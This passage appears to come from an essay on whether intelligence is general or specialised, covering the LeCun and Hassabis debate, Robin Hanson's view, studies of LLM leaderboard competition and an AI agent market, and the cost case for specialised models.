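Goldfeder and colleagues argue that even people are specialists, and that they seem general because they judge generality by the tasks people can do. They consider Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human chess player ever, good at chess only by human standards, because ordinary computers play far better.

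LeCun had made a similar claim on a podcast in 2025. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and accused him of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, which would mean doing well at every possible problem. Elon Musk agreed with Hassabis. According to Goldfeder and colleagues, the two men argue that a human brain is general because it could learn anything a computer can compute, given enough time, memory and data.

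Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people always have limited time and memory, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. This seems correct, but it doesn't contradict what Hassabis said about learning without those limits. The two sides disagree mostly about which standard to use for "general".

The dispute matters less for careers than it seems. Every existing occupation is something people can learn, so both sides can agree that people are adaptable enough for a wide range of occupations.

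A commenter on the forum post defended the value of general ability by pointing out that people became chemical engineers and programmers before evolution had produced any creature specialised for those jobs. This would be hard to explain if general ability were a poor way to become good at a particular task. The post's author replied that a little understanding and planning may help a great deal, but that this doesn't show that more would add much.

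#### Many partly specialised tools

The economist Robin Hanson thinks intelligence consists of many tools, none of them fully general. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in 2019, he argues that most useful knowledge is specific. He says people learn many specific things at school and at work and only a few very general ones, and that differences in productivity between firms also come mostly from many specific things. He sees no reason to expect intelligence to be different.

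Hanson thinks people expect intelligence to have a simple core because they associate it with academic brilliance. They suppose the mathematician John von Neumann was better than others in about five important ways, but he could have been better in 100,000 small ways. Hanson said evidence of single innovations that greatly improved a whole system could change his mind.

If Hanson is right, AI should become good at one occupation after another as developers add the tools each needs. He also thought in 2019 that human-level AI was probably at least a century away. That forecast now looks wrong, since Mollick describes Claude Fable 5.2 as "almost" AGI. But Hanson could still be right that AI needs many specific tools. Training on a wide range of text may produce thousands of them inside one model without anyone designing them separately. Another reply to the forum post similarly suggested that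 general intelligence might be an ability to create specialised modules for each new field.

Goldfeder and colleagues point out that some large models already direct each query to particular groups of parameters, which they regard as specialisation inside a system that only seems general. For someone choosing an AI to do a job, however, such a model is still a generalist, because the same product can do both legal work and engineering.

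### Competition between general and specialised models

#### Competition between developers

If AI developers faced the same pressures as people, we might expect one to sell only legal models and another only engineering models. In *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) analyse when this would happen. In their model, each developer divides its investment among several capabilities and tries to beat its rivals in as many comparisons as possible.

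Developers with the same technology can end up with the same pattern of strengths, but large enough differences in technology can make them specialise completely. In one example with two developers and two capabilities, each developer is four times as effective as the other in one capability and invests only in that one. With the same amounts invested, they could not both specialise completely if each were less than twice as effective as its rival in its stronger capability.

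Raman and colleagues then examined ratings from LM Arena, a site where people choose the better of two models' answers. The data covered 422 models from 59 organisations between March 2024 and September 2026, in eight categories such as coding, mathematics and creative writing. After adjusting for each developer's overall strength and each category's difficulty, they found that in 29 of 104 combinations of developer and category, the developer was either relatively strong in every quarter or relatively weak in every quarter. Cohere, for example, was always relatively strong in creative writing.

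Chance would produce almost no such streaks if the quarters were independent. The quarters aren't fully independent, because a developer's best model may stay the same for several of them, but the differences seem real, though limited. When a developer was 10 points further behind the leader in one category, its next model typically improved by 4.8 points more in that category. Differences between developers' patterns of strengths first grew and then shrank.

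The gap in overall quality between the first-ranked and tenth-ranked models also fell by 53% between July 2024 and September 2026. People still chose different models. On OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, usage spread across more than twice as many developers, by a measure that gives more weight to those with larger shares.

Developers therefore seem to behave more like general practitioners with different strengths than like people in separate professions. This fits the economics of copying, since a developer that improves its model at mathematics can keep selling it for creative writing. But the categories are much narrower than occupations, and the study compares general-purpose developers only with one another, so it can't show how a general model would do against one built for a single profession.

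#### A market of AI agents

*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested specialists against a generalist more directly, using an artificial market in which AI agents bid to take the next step in a task. The highest bidder acts and pays its bid to the agent that acted before it, so an agent earns money by leaving the task in a state that others will pay to continue from. The system removes agents that go bankrupt and creates new versions of those that grow rich.

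In one set of tasks, agents answered financial questions about company filings. There were four tools, and each specialist had access to one. Qi and colleagues then added a generalist with access to all four. The number of generalists grew briefly after about eleven tasks, then fell back to one, while two types of specialist grew to between five and eight agents each. Qi and colleagues explain that the specialists developed precise instructions for their part of the work, while the generalist's instructions became long and unfocused.

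This is evidence for specialised roles but not for specialised models, because all the agents ran on the same model and differed only in their instructions, tools and finances. It is as if a firm gave copies of one versatile employee different job descriptions. The auction rules may also have affected the result, because each new agent automatically bids slightly more than its competitors and never changes its bid.

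Dividing the work did not always improve the results. On the financial questions, the market of specialists averaged 52.5% over several runs, compared with 45% for a single agent with all the tools. In mathematics, the market's best run scored 57.0%, compared with 51.9% for a single agent. But its average was only 43.9%, so a user who could not pick the best run in advance would have done better with the single agent. The mathematics agents used a small, older model and could write only short answers, which may have lowered their scores.

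#### The cost of running a specialised model

Neither study compares the cost of a specialised model with that of an equally good general model. A large general model can be expensive to run because each answer requires a lot of computation, much of which may be unnecessary for a simple task. A smaller specialised model may do the same task for less, but building it also costs money.

Suppose a general model costs $1.00 per task, and a specialist costs $0.20 per task plus $400,000 to build. The specialist saves $0.80 per task, so it becomes cheaper overall after 500,000 tasks. If the price of the general model then falls to $0.40, the saving shrinks to $0.20 and the specialist needs 2 million tasks to pay for itself. Falling prices for general models can therefore make a specialist a bad investment even if it remains cheaper to run.

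Specialised models are most likely to be worthwhile for narrow tasks that firms repeat in huge volumes, such as extracting the same details from millions of invoices. A whole occupation is usually more varied. A law firm that used separate models for research, drafting and correspondence would have to build or buy each one and coordinate them, so it may prefer to pay more per task for one model that can do all three.
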